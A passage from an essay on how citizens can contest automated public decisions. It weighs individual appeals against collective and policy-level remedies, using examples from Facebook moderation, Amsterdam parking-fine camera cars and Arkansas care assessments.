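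The interviewees thought that a challenge to the system itself would work better if people made it together. One said he wouldn't try to discredit the AI if he was the only person he knew with a letter, but might join a group of people who had all received one. Several wanted an independent third party to help them, and the interviewees broadly agreed that finding the system's mistakes was not the citizen's job. They all had university degrees and were responding to an imaginary letter. A few admitted that they would not normally have read the information about the system, so real recipients would probably question it less.

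An appeal may also fail to make a decision feel fair. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several appeal designs in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), a large online experiment about social-media moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made people see the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, people disputed the decision, but many also objected to the goal of moderation, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system, which a form for disputing one decision can do little to address.

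The experiment concerned a private company's platform and measured how people felt, not whether appeals corrected errors. Someone in Arkansas who regains her care through a second assessment is much better off, even if she still thinks the system is unfair.

### When an appeal is enough

Appeals can work well for parking fines in Amsterdam. Camera cars read number plates, and a program checks whether each driver has paid. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) explains that an inspector looks at four photographs before the city issues a fine, in case the driver was unloading or waiting at a traffic light. The driver then has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs. The dispute is usually about a fact, both sides can see the evidence, and cancelling one fine doesn't affect anybody else's.

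In such cases an appeal has advantages over a protest. The reviewer has to consider reasons, so good evidence can count for more than how loudly someone complains. A reviewer who is independent of the original decision also has less reason to defend it. The agency can keep costs down by setting deadlines and limiting the grounds for appeal, whereas Boston's school district could not control how many parents came to its meeting or what they said.

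But the limits that make appeals cheap to run also exclude objections to the rule itself. If the only grounds are "wrong data" and "wrong calculation", a pupil cannot appeal on the basis that her school's history should not decide her grade. Limits on who may appeal can also skew the results, as they do in favour of developers in English planning appeals. Widening the grounds would not fully solve the problem. A reviewer who decided that Jones needed 40 hours because 19 were too few would have to decide the same for everyone in her group, in effect rewriting the state's care budget one case at a time. Legislators, or an agency that has consulted the public, should make that decision.

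*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues for remedies that fix both outcomes and rules. Alfrink and colleagues suggest how a city might connect the two through five feedback loops for public AI. The first lets people contest individual decisions. The second and third give citizens a say in how the city develops a system and in the policy behind it. The last two are used to find patterns in these disputes, so that repeated complaints reach the system's developers and the policymakers. Under this scheme, if a hundred people appealed parking fines from one street with a confusing sign, the city would replace the sign as well as refund the fines.

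The 17 Amsterdam civil servants whom Alfrink and colleagues interviewed warned that the citizens who take part may not represent the rest, that new channels have to fit with the elected council's role, and that the city would need more staff with the right skills. The last two loops also depend on figures covering many cases. In Arkansas, De Liban complained in 2019 that the department did not consistently track how many people gained or lost hours, by how much, or why. Without those figures, neither the department nor the legislators could tell a series of individual mistakes from a fault in the rule.
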